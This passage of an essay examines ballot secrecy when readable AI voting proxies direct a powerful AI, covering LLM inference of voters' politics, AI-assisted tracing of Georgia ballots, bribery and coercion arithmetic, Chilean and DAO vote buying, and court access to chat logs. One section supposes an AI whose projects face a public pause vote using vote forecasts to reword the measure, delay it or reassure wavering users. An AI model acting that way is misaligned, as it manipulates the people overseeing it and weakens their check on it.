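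Local measures are harder to guess. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested language models on Taiwanese survey questions and found that the models did best on opinions closely tied to party, such as which party is more competent, and worse on matters of personal judgement. A rent cap probably falls in between, since some homeowners who always vote for the left would oppose it and some conservative tenants would want it badly.

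The accuracy of a model also means little until one knows how common the opinion is. Suppose 100 people in Mary's building voted and five opposed the ban. A model that is right about 92% of people on each side would flag 4.6 of the five, and also 7.6 of the 95 who voted as the landlord wished. Only 38% of the flagged tenants would really have opposed the ban. In general, if a model is right with probability a about both groups, and a share b of the tenants dissented, then

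P(dissented | flagged) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

| Share of tenants who dissented | Model right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| One in five | 37% | 50% | 74% |
| One in twenty | 11% | 17% | 38% |

Mainz and colleagues give Mary herself a 92% probability, which should already take her neighbours' views into account. To reach that probability in a building with five dissenters, the model would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. A salesman could easily quote the model's accuracy to the landlord and let him mistake it for the probability for Mary.

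The error doesn't make the tenants safer. A landlord who believes the report may evict all twelve people it flags, including seven or eight who agreed with him. With a secret ballot, those seven or eight cannot prove how they voted. With proxies, they could show him their logs, and a tenant who refused would stand out.

A proxy's log also reveals the most about people whose votes outsiders are worst at guessing. These are people who break with their party or their neighbours, and anyone voting on a measure that doesn't follow party lines. For a committed partisan in a presidential election, the log adds little to what a stranger can already guess, at least if the stranger is content with 90% accuracy.

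### Political views in ordinary conversation

Before chatbots, inferring people's politics from their online behaviour required a specialist and a large dataset. Mainz and colleagues cite a 2017 study that predicted voting intentions in a multi-party system from Facebook likes with 60 to 70% accuracy, and a 2019 model that reached 82.5% for the 2016 US presidential election. A user can now give a language model a person's posts and ask about that person's politics, without training a model for the task.

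In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well two language models could guess people's party from their online writing. They studied 3,511 users of Debate.org, a site for structured arguments, who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in one of two partisan forums. For each Reddit user, they collected up to 100 recent comments from outside those two forums. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B guessed each writer's party from one text at a time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

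The scores below are F1 scores, which for two groups of equal size come close to the share of people classified correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit when it guessed from a single text. Its scores rose when the researchers combined its guesses about each person and counted only the ones it was most confident about. With this method, it scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit using only texts from non-political categories, and 0.750 and 0.829 using political texts. Avoiding political discussion would therefore have given a person on Reddit very little protection.

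Arguments about religion revealed a writer's politics nearly as well as arguments about politics did, while sport, music and fashion revealed less. The revealing words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", and also words that both sides used equally often, such as "abortion", where the model presumably relied on what the writer said about it. Someone who wanted to hide her politics would have trouble knowing which of her comments to delete.

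These scores probably overstate the danger to an average voter in one respect and understate it in another. Everyone in the sample had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the researchers chose nearly equal numbers from each side, as in the top row of the table above. In a precinct where one voter in twenty dissents, a model that is right 80% of the time would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a landlord today would use a better model and know things about his tenant that aren't in her comments.

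### The Georgia ballots

In Georgia, an outsider could recover actual ballots rather than just guess at them. Max Springer, whose work with an AI agent was described earlier, had no background in security research and had never been to the state. He used a $20 subscription, and the agent built the tools in a couple of hours. It neither refused nor raised concerns, he wrote for Princeton CITP in August 2026.

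He could put 1.52 million ballots back in the order in which people cast them, which was 98.9% of the in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. The order alone doesn't identify voters, but with the two kinds of public file he started with, he could tie about 1% of early in-person voters to a single ballot with certainty. That is about six times the share of voters exposed in Maricopa, though the Georgia election was a primary, where small groups are more common. After obtaining further records for two places, he matched most of the 650 early voters in Heard County to a specific ballot and the rest to within a single swap, and he reported the same result for 1,860 early voters at one busy vote centre in Cherokee County. Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*, put the total at more than 2,200 people identified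 "with fair certainty".

A reader objected under Springer's post that he had no way to check these matches. People who sign in together may scan their ballots in a different order, and one voter who leaves without scanning could cause mismatches for everyone after her. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office also told Groves that the matching took a fair amount of guessing. Some of the matches may well be wrong, but the objection doesn't apply to the 1% for whom only one ballot was possible. The flaw didn't let anyone change votes, and Groves found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

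Researchers had disclosed the flaw in October 2022, and a corrected version of the software had been available since March 2023. Georgia never installed it. Officials had estimated the cost at $15 million, and the legislature didn't provide the money. In July 2026 the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the data from public releases. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reported that the office would also black out identifying information itself and was working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records. In August the State Election Board rejected a rule that would have forced the update before the November elections, partly because some members doubted they had the authority. According to Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Election Board Meets on AI Ballot Secrecy Flaw* (2026), the board held an emergency meeting on 1 October,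 less than two weeks before early voting began.

The state's remedy hides the records from the public, but some people who handle them can still see them. Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) describes a suit that the coalition's director and two other voters filed on 13 November. They want a court to stop VotingWorks, which helps Georgia audit its elections, from accepting traceable files. VotingWorks says it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs say this often isn't enough to make them untraceable. One plaintiff, who has no technical training, reports that she used AI to match voters in a rural county to their primary ballots within a few hours.

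Sterling told Brumback that anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes would find postal ballots easier. He is probably right about a coercer with one victim. But someone has to be present to watch each postal voter, while anyone with the Georgia files could look up thousands of people long after the election without their ever knowing.

### An AI that can predict the people directing it

If the public used votes to direct a very capable AI, the AI itself might be the observer to worry about, because it could predict people's votes without opening their proxies. Many voters would probably also use it, or something built on the same model, as an everyday assistant. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that ordinary chats routinely contain sensitive material which, combined with other disclosures, can reveal things users don't expect. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*,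 ChatGPT's answers changed with the apparent politics of test users who had never named a party. They had only given it their opinions on diversity programmes, abortion, gun rights and vaccination.

The AI could also do more with a mediocre prediction than a landlord can. A landlord needs to know how a particular tenant voted. The AI's operators, or the AI itself if its training rewarded it for getting proposals approved, would need only a decent forecast of the total and a list of people who might go either way. Suppose 10,000 citizens are about to vote on whether to pause one of the AI's projects, and the forecast shows a narrow majority for the pause. The AI could suggest different wording or a later date, or give a few hundred wavering users slightly more reassuring answers that week. The vote would then be a much weaker check on the AI, even though every ballot remained secret.

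Vote privacy covers only what an observer learns from the voting system. If an observer was 92% sure of Mary's vote before the election and learns nothing from the count, they are still 92% sure afterwards, and her vote is private by that standard. Better encryption wouldn't help against such predictions, so protection has to come from limits on what anyone may infer, keep and disclose.

A limit on inference is most practical for the AI that the public directs. Its operators could bar it from predicting the votes of named citizens. Auditors could test compliance by giving it the chat histories of invented citizens who differ only in their politics, then comparing how it describes the same measure to each. The same rule would be hard to enforce against a landlord with a $20 subscription. If chatbots declined to guess people's politics, he could use an ordinary statistical model instead. In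 the Taiwanese study, such a model got 56.1% of answers right on unification with China, while language models got only 23.3%, perhaps because their safety training made them cautious.

Limits on keeping data can protect secrecy more than limits on access, since data that doesn't exist can't be leaked. Marilyn Marks, the Coalition's director, told Brumback that Georgia should stop recording the traceable information instead of restricting who sees it. David Jefferson, commenting on Springer's post, suggested doing this by storing the ballots sorted by their contents, so that the file holds no trace of the order in which people voted. An AI that the public directs could similarly keep totals and delete any predictions about individuals as soon as they are no longer needed, or never make them.

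Limits on disclosure are the weakest safeguard on their own. Revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia, as a member of the election board pointed out to Brumback, but a sheriff, a tax assessor or an employer could act on the knowledge without revealing it, as Mary's landlord did when he evicted her over the rent. A ban on holding lists of predicted votes would be easier to enforce than a ban on acting on them, because an inspector can search a company's files but can't inspect a landlord's motives. Such a ban would need an exception for AI voting proxies, since each one is a stored prediction of how a named citizen will vote.

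## How a readable proxy makes bribery and threats enforceable

The data company's report on Mary described her, and nothing she did in the voting booth could change it. If her landlord had offered her $500 to vote for the ban, the report would still have put her at 92% against it, whether or not she voted as he asked. A proxy's preference record and model, by contrast, produce the vote. An owner who wants her proxy to vote as her landlord wishes has to change something in it, and the landlord can look for that change before the vote.

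### The buyer's condition

Suppose that voting as a buyer wants would cost a voter c, the least she would accept for voting against her own opinion. The buyer offers her b and pays only if some check suggests that she obeyed. She passes the check with probability p₁ if she obeys and p₀ if she doesn't. Obeying is then worth p₁b − c to her, and disobeying is worth p₀b, so the bribe works only if

b(p₁ − p₀) ≥ c

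The size of the bribe depends on the gap between the two probabilities. A check that everyone passes is useless to the buyer, and so is a prediction, however accurate, that stays the same whatever the voter does. The table shows the smallest payment that would work if c is $40. The probabilities are invented, except for Mary's 8% chance of having supported the ban.

| What the buyer relies on | p₁ | p₀ | Smallest payment |
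|---|---|---|---|
| Her word, after a secret ballot | 1 | 1 | None works |
| A prediction from her traits | 0.08 | 0.08 | None works |
| A photograph of her ballot | 0.95 | 0.50 | $89 |
| A proxy she can sometimes doctor | 0.95 | 0.35 | $67 |
| A proxy she can't change before the vote | 0.99 | 0.02 | $41 |

A photograph of a marked ballot is weak proof of how someone voted, because the voter can take the picture, tell the officials she has made a mistake and ask for a fresh ballot. She could cheat in a similar way with a proxy by instructing it to vote no on the rent cap, showing the landlord the instruction and changing it back that evening. Suppose obeying costs her $40, she gets away with cheating 35% of the time, and an honest check wrongly fails her 5% of the time when she has obeyed. The landlord then has to offer at least 40 / (0.95 − 0.35), or about $67, for her to gain as much by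 obeying as by cheating. If she obeys, she can expect to receive about $63, which is $23 more than obeying costs her. The landlord has to give her that extra $23 because she could expect the same amount by accepting his offer and disobeying.

The same calculation applies to threats. If the landlord will impose a loss L on her whenever the check fails, obeying is the safer choice when L(p₁ − p₀) ≥ c. A threat is cheaper for him than a bribe because he pays nothing to tenants who obey and acts only against those who fail the check. At p₁ = 0.95, five in every hundred tenants who obeyed would fail the check and be punished anyway.

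The buyer can also learn c by reading a proxy. An accurate record shows how much each issue matters to its owner, so he can see which tenants hardly care about the rent cap and offer them a few dollars. He needn't waste money on tenants who rated the issue's importance 5 out of 5 or who were going to vote no anyway.

The formula depends on the voter's own estimate of the two probabilities, and many voters don't trust official secrecy. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* found that Americans who had never voted were especially likely to doubt that their votes would stay private. Before the 2010 general election, the researchers wrote to registered voters explaining how the law and the polling place protect ballot secrecy. Turnout rose among people with no record of voting but didn't appear to change among people who had voted before. A landlord could exploit the same doubts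 by bluffing, since tenants who believe he can read their proxies may obey him even if he can't.

### Chile, 1958

Chile closed the gap between p₁ and p₀ by law. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers, so a farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Many farm workers were inquilinos, who lived and worked permanently on large estates. Landlords taught them to sign their names so they could register, and went with them to vote. The new law put all the parties on one official ballot. During the debate, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that they would have only two or three senators without the old system.

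*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) compares the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 Chilean municipalities, split into two halves by the number of inquilinos relative to registered voters. In the half with more inquilinos, the vote share of the right-wing parties, which the landowners traditionally supported, fell from 49.1% to 18.8%. In the other half it fell from 32.1% to 15.9%. The right's advantage where landlords had more workers to control thus shrank from 17 points to about 3. Rural life alone doesn't explain the 1957 advantage, because municipalities with many farm workers of other kinds gave the right no extra support that year.

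The size of the effect is uncertain. The average number of votes cast in a municipality rose from 2,876 to 7,248 between the two elections, so many of the voters in 1965 were new. The Christian Democrats, a young centrist party, were also growing fast and appealed to rural voters. The big drop in the right's vote also came late. By 1961, the first parliamentary election under the new ballot, its average share across the municipalities had fallen only from 40.7% to 35.2%. Baland and Robinson expected the reform to take time to work, which is plausible, since a worker might want to see a few neighbours disobey safely before he tried it. But when they allowed each province to follow its own trend, the estimated effect shrank, and in some versions they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

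Land prices provide a second kind of evidence. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that the reform lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where ties between landlords and inquilinos predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

Baland and Robinson also explain why landlords controlled these votes more cheaply than parties could have bought them. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he has to reward them for results. Suppose a worker needs e to compensate him for working hard, and hard work raises the chance of a good harvest from l to h. In the simplest case, the bonus for a good harvest must then be at least e/(h − l). This condition has the same form as the vote buyer's, and it likewise leaves the worker with more than he needs to compensate him for his effort. A landlord who can see how the worker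 votes can threaten to take this surplus away over an election, and the control costs him little beyond the wages he already pays.

### New York and the payment to stay at home

The evidence from the United States is more mixed. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) tested the claim that the secret ballot had lowered reported turnout by suppressing rural corruption. They examined turnout in New York from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysed election stories in the newspapers of the time. They concluded that neither this explanation nor its main rival, which attributed the decline to voters' behaviour rather than voting rules, fitted the details well, and they proposed a mixture of the two. After the reform, the newspapers reported less vote buying but more people taking money to stay at home.

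That makes sense if buyers pay for what they can check. A party agent outside a polling place could no longer see how anyone voted, but he could see who turned up. *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (Nichter 2008) describes the opposite tactic, in which a party rewards its own lukewarm supporters for turning up and doesn't need to see their votes. *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates* (Heckelman 1995) attributes a 7-percentage-point fall in turnout to the secret ballot, after controlling for other election laws. Heckelman's explanation is that parties stopped paying once they couldn't verify votes, and without the payments many people didn't think voting was worth the trouble.

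Newspaper stories are weak evidence of how common vote buying was, since partisan papers had every reason to accuse the other party. *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* notes how quickly scholars moved from such local stories to theories about the whole political system. A decline in vote buying may also have been partly a cause of the secret ballot as well as a result of it. Aidt and Jensen (2012), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that higher incomes, cities and schooling had made votes expensive and voters harder to control, so fewer politicians saw a point in defending open voting. They found evidence that turnout in the American states and Britain fell less after ballot reform where these changes had gone further. Some vote buying would probably have died out even without the secret ballot, and some survived it, since a party with good local contacts can often find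 out enough about how people voted.

If proxies voted automatically, there would be little reason to pay people to vote, but paying them to abstain would become easier. A landlord could ask his tenant to switch off her proxy for a month, and if the system publishes who took part, he could confirm that she did it without seeing any votes. With thousands of votes a year, she wouldn't have time to vote by hand in the proxy's place.

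### One inspection for a thousand votes

Suppose a buyer of postal votes pays an assistant $5 per voter to watch them fill in the ballot. He might do this for a close mayoral race, but he wouldn't spend $5 to verify a vote he could buy for ten cents, such as one on a library's opening hours.

If he spends the same $5 inspecting a proxy that will cast the next 1,000 votes, inspection costs him half a cent per vote. At p₁ − p₀ = 0.6, he has to pay about 17 cents for a vote that its owner values at ten cents. He could therefore buy 1,000 such votes for around $167 and verify them for $5, whereas separate inspections would have cost $5,000. Cheap inspection makes it worth buying votes on minor questions that nobody would have bothered to corrupt before. Most votes might be of this kind in a system where the public directs an AI, and their combined effect would be large.

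One inspection is only good for 1,000 votes if the proxy stays as it was. At 4,500 votes a year, 1,000 votes take about 81 days, and the owner could undo the change on the first evening. The buyer can reply with surprise checks. If he checks a given vote with probability q, and otherwise pays without looking, the condition becomes

b · q(p₁ − p₀) ≥ c

Someone who checks only one vote in ten needs a stake ten times as large, so a $67 bribe becomes $667. Most vote buyers couldn't afford that, but a landlord already has a large stake in the lease. Suppose that moving would cost his tenant $2,000. If he threatens not to renew her lease and inspects her log once before he decides, she would give up votes worth up to $1,200 to her in total. That might be thirty votes she values at $40 each, or all 4,500 of the year's votes if she values them at about 27 cents on average.

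### What a coercer can demand

A coercer's simplest demand is to see his victim's preference record. From it he can learn what she thinks and how strongly, and whether she has added the instruction he asked for. But the record doesn't prove how the proxy will vote. The model may weigh an entry differently from the way he reads it, and if she controls the screen, she can show him an edited copy. If the proxy asks her before it votes on certain issues, her private answer could matter more than anything in the record.

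Someone who bribes or threatens a proxy's owner can better predict her vote by giving the proxy the official text of the measure and asking how it would vote. The answer will probably match the actual vote. This check catches an owner who writes "vote no on rent caps" at the top of her record and cancels it in a note further down. It can fail if she changes the record afterwards, if the provider updates the model, or if the model's answers vary from one run to the next. He also needs the final text, because a check made on a draft in February may be wrong by March if the council has added an exemption for small landlords.

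A coercer can dictate the record's contents instead of checking them. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers could craft inputs that change how a digital twin behaves, and so change the collective result of many twins. A coercer needs no technical skill to do this, since he can have the owner type the words herself. A sentence such as "I oppose any limit on what landlords may charge" could decide votes he hasn't heard of yet. But the model has to reconcile it with years of contrary entries, and might apply it to parking fees. The broader the sentence, the more votes she gives up, so c rises and he has to offer more. A careful coercer will therefore ask for something narrow. If he dictates the same sentence to forty tenants, an auditor comparing records may notice, as Low and colleagues noticed the Habermolt opinions that all began alike.

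Of the demands a briber or coercer might make of a voter, standing access is the most dangerous. With her password, or a permission that lets him view her account at any time, he can see every edit, test and log entry, so she can't change her proxy's instructions back without his knowing. Software can monitor 200 accounts for him and alert him when any of them departs from his instructions. Such access avoids most of the weaknesses of the other demands, but it creates evidence against him. A device that reads 200 people's voting records leaves traces on the provider's servers, which a prosecutor could use if somebody looks for them. He also can't be sure that he sees everything. An override vote, which the owner casts directly to replace the proxy's vote, would defeat him if it never appeared in her log. So would a fake credential, a voting code that looks genuine to him but whose votes are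 left out of the count without his knowing.

### Families and employers

A husband who set up his wife's proxy for her may have ongoing access to it without ever demanding it. He knows her phone's passcode and can easily check the log over breakfast. She might be able to fool a stranger with a doctored record, but he has heard her talk about politics for years and would notice if it didn't sound like her. He might punish her with a week of bad temper, which she may mind more than losing $67.

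This kind of pressure is hard to forbid. Election scholars Elklit and Maley, quoted by Mainz and colleagues, place pressure within families in a grey area between illegal coercion and legitimate persuasion. Inspection by relatives is also often useful. A daughter who helps her nearly blind father correct his proxy's mistakes needs the same access as a daughter who bullies him. A ban on family access would leave him without that help, and a bullying daughter would probably ignore it. The better hope is that he can act later without her seeing, either alone or with an official's help.

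Employers can make more serious threats and are easier to regulate. American employers in the 1870s and 1880s forced many workers to choose between their jobs and their votes. Baland and Robinson suggest three reasons why such control was still more common on farms than in cities. Factory jobs may have paid a smaller premium over what workers could earn elsewhere, city workers had other job options, and employers found it harder to monitor workers' politics in anonymous towns. Readable proxies would remove the third obstacle. A warehouse company with 5,000 staff could ask them all for access to their proxies as easily as it asks for their bank details.

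An employer that wanted to read its workers' proxies would be unlikely to call this a political test. It might say that it needed to check for conflicts of interest, or offer a free proxy as a staff benefit and keep the administrator's password. The workers most at risk would be those whose jobs pay much better than their alternatives, as the inquilinos' jobs did. A threat of dismissal would work much better on an immigrant worker whose visa depends on her employer than on a nurse who can find another job within a week.

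### The reluctant delegate

A coercer may not need to break into a voting system that gives his victim a legal way to make her votes public. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) identifies this problem in liquid democracy, where voters can pass their votes to a delegate of their choice. Delegates who vote on behalf of others generally have to vote in public so that their supporters can hold them to account. If anyone may become a delegate, a coercer can order a voter to become one. Even if she represents only herself, her votes are now public, and he can check that she votes as he ordered.

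As a remedy, Ford considers requiring a minimum number of supporters before a delegate may vote publicly, but he doubts that any number would be a good one. A high threshold would prevent people from choosing an unknown neighbour as their delegate, which is much of the system's appeal. It also might not stop corruption, since national politicians have millions of supporters and still listen to donors.

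Ford prefers to separate two roles that the same person may hold. As a delegate, she publishes a platform and votes in public on behalf of anyone who supports it. As a voter, she privately chooses which delegate to support, and she can choose someone other than herself. The landlord can make her publish a platform against rent control, but he can't make her or anyone else give it a vote. Ford compares her to a celebrity whose face someone has bought for an advertisement.

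This only works if the landlord can't find out how many people supported her platform. If the official results show that it had no supporters, she plainly didn't support it herself. Ford therefore proposes publishing support only above some minimum, or adding random noise to the figures, so that nobody can tell zero supporters from one. Where a gang might threaten a whole neighbourhood unless most of it backs the gang's candidate, he would set a much higher minimum or add much more noise. Either measure leaves the public knowing less about who holds power.

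With AI voting proxies, a landlord could use the same trick by ordering the tenant to make her proxy public, perhaps as a service to voters who share her views. Many systems would have good reason to allow this, since public proxies are easy to audit. Ford's separation would still protect her if her public proxy didn't cast her own vote. But with so many votes to cast, she would need a second proxy with its own record. A landlord who understood the system would ask to see that one too, so it would protect her only if she could plausibly deny that it existed.

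### Vote buying by software

In decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the blockchain bodies for which Buterin suggested AI stewards, a buyer can often check votes as easily as he could check a readable proxy. Members usually hold tokens that count as votes, and anyone can usually see how each account voted. Members vote on funds as well as rules, and DAOs together held more than $17 billion in November 2023, according to *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023), so buyers have a financial motive to influence these votes.

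*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes services that let people buy the use of other members' votes. It notes that small holders can rationally sell theirs for little money, and that delegates, who vote for many others, could be especially attractive targets. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) adds that software can both carry out such a purchase and verify it. Buyer and seller then have little need to trust each other, and that need used to be one of the main obstacles to a market in votes. The 2025 paper also says the practice may well be legal, as vote buying among company shareholders increasingly is.

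The other old obstacle was scale, because a buyer has to corrupt a great many people when voting power is widely spread. To find out whether anyone could realistically do that, Austgen and colleagues built two working prototypes for buying votes confidentially and in bulk. They concluded that bulk vote buying was a realistic danger for the future but not yet a current one, because power in most DAOs was still so concentrated that a buyer could simply approach a few large token holders.

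A public vote on how to direct an AI would spread power as widely as possible by giving each person one vote. Suppose 10,000 citizens vote through readable proxies on whether to pause one of the AI's projects, and 5,200 of the proxies are set to vote for the pause. A company that wants the project to continue has to get 201 of those proxies switched. At $67 for each vote and $5 for each inspection, that would cost a little over $14,000, or less if the company used the records to find the 201 owners who cared least. Software could make the offers, inspect the proxies and pay the sellers in an afternoon.

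## What providers, courts and governments can read

A landlord who wants to read his tenant's proxy has to get access through her. The company that runs the proxy already has her preference record, and a court or a police force can get it from the company without her help.

### Where the record is kept

A preference record goes through five stages, from the first interview to deletion. The table shows who can read it at each stage if the host uses ordinary encryption and holds the keys.

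| Stage | A company hosts the proxy | The state hosts the proxy | The proxy runs on the owner's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The company and any reviewers it uses | The election office and its contractors | Anyone in the room |
| Storage | Staff with access, hackers, courts | Officials with access, hackers, courts, perhaps other agencies | Anyone with her passcode, police with a warrant |
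| Voting time | The company whose servers run the model | The office whose servers run it | Nobody else, unless the proxy looks something up online |
| Backup | The company, and perhaps its storage supplier | The state's archive | Her cloud company, if she backs up her phone |
| Deletion | The company, until it deletes the record or for as long as a court forbids that | The state, for as long as public records law requires | Nobody, unless an old backup survives |

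A secure enclave, which hides data from the machine's operator, could remove the host from the third row.

If a company runs the proxy, strangers may read the record from the start. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger. Human reviewers read the flagged conversations and report a user to the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. A proxy provider might well do the same, so if a tenant told her proxy that she wanted to hurt the mayor, a reviewer could also read her views on rent control. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a more serious allegation, from a proposed class action, that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.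 In another privacy suit, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties.

Keeping the proxy on the owner's device would shut these people out, but it would mean using a weaker model, because the strongest language models need far more memory than a phone has. This might reduce accuracy only slightly, since newer models imitated people no better than older ones in the Twin-2K-500 studies, but a small model would probably be easier to fool with text hidden in a measure. Information can also leak from a device. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), adapted from a lawyer's talk, notes that even locally run models depend on outside services for things like search and billing, and that these services keep logs. A proxy could avoid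 searching for "rent cap exemptions" the night before a vote by downloading every measure in advance. At ten kilobytes each, a year's 4,500 measures would take up 45 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

It is harder to say which arrangement is most secure. A company can afford security specialists, while many people put off updating their phones for months. But a break-in at a company may expose two million records, while a phone holds only one. A husband who knows his wife's passcode can read her record wherever it is stored. The police may not need a warrant to search a phone. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent when officers ask them to open their phones, although they have the right to refuse.

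Phones that can run a decent model are expensive, so a tenant with a cheap or shared phone would have to choose between a worse proxy and one that a company can read. The state could host the same proxy for everyone free of charge, but the government of the day would then have a record of its users' political opinions.

### Reading millions of records at once

A tenant may be able to fool her landlord with a doctored record, but not her provider. Her proxy votes based on the record the provider holds, so falsifying that record would also falsify her vote.

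A provider also doesn't have to approach anyone. Suppose it holds two million records, and its model can answer a question about each one for a tenth of a cent. For $2,000 it could find out how every owner's proxy would vote on a new tax on data centres, then sort the owners by how much they care and which argument might change their minds, without any of them knowing. The provider could sell the list to a campaign, or update the model so that its assessments of the measure were slightly less favourable. If the votes directed a powerful AI, the company that built it would be the worst host, because the company would know how everyone deciding whether to pause its projects was likely to vote.

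A provider is in some ways less dangerous than a landlord, because a regulator can watch one company more easily than 50,000 landlords, and a company has a reputation to lose. But even an honest company may have to give its records to a court or government.

### Orders to keep and hand over chats

A copyright case is the largest test so far of whether courts will protect chatbot logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copied text. In January 2025 the magistrate judge handling the evidence refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say it would. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested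 the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order suspended this for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. How much privacy people had therefore depended on their contract.

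District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A judge in an election case could similarly infer that some owners delete their proxies' logs because they sold their votes.

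OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement between the two sides. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Accounts linked to a list of named websites got no such relief. Most Europeans' deletions therefore eventually took effect, after a court in New York had overridden them for four and a half months.

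The publishers also wanted to read the logs, and first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) described handing over the whole sample as one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal district court had ever approved. Judge Stein rejected the company's objections on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to address users' privacy.

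OpenAI complied. In March Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), left the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details.

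Suppose a campaign loses a vote on a rent cap by 300 votes and sues the provider, claiming that its model misread the measure. The proxies' logs would be the best evidence, much more relevant than most of the 20 million chats were to the Times. Removing names would protect the owners less than it protected ChatGPT's users, since a year of votes can identify a person. A court could instead have an expert examine the logs on the provider's premises and report only the error rate.

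An order to preserve logs would also stop a provider from deleting the answers an owner gives just before each vote. A court could hardly give the same order to two million people with proxies on their phones.

Government demands for chatbot data are still rare but growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Most such demands presumably name a suspect, but Loeb & Loeb describe a US warrant that required a provider to identify one from his prompts. Homeland Security knew that an unidentified man had discussed certain child abuse topics with the chatbot. A judge would probably refuse a warrant for the names of everyone whose proxy opposes a tax, because opposing a tax isn't a crime. It would be harder to refuse a warrant for the names of everyone whose record contains a sentence that a known vote buyer dictated,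 because the police would be investigating a crime. That warrant would also show them how each of those people voted.

### Privilege for conversations with an AI

A privilege lets people keep relevant evidence from a court. Several litigants claimed one for their chatbot conversations in 2026, with mixed results.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. The work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, didn't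 apply because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and argue that it would strip the privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. Judge Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Loeb & Loeb therefore go too far in interpreting the ruling to mean that chats like Heppner's could never be privileged.

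Judges in civil cases have been more willing to protect chat records. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, who was representing himself in a business dispute. She followed a Colorado decision, *Morgan v. V2X*, which held that people can reasonably expect some privacy when using AI tools even though they know a company is storing their information. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). A day before Fischer's ruling, a Texas judge protected a non-lawyer's chats after reading them in private (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) adds that the plaintiff still had to disclose which discovery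 materials it had shared with ChatGPT.

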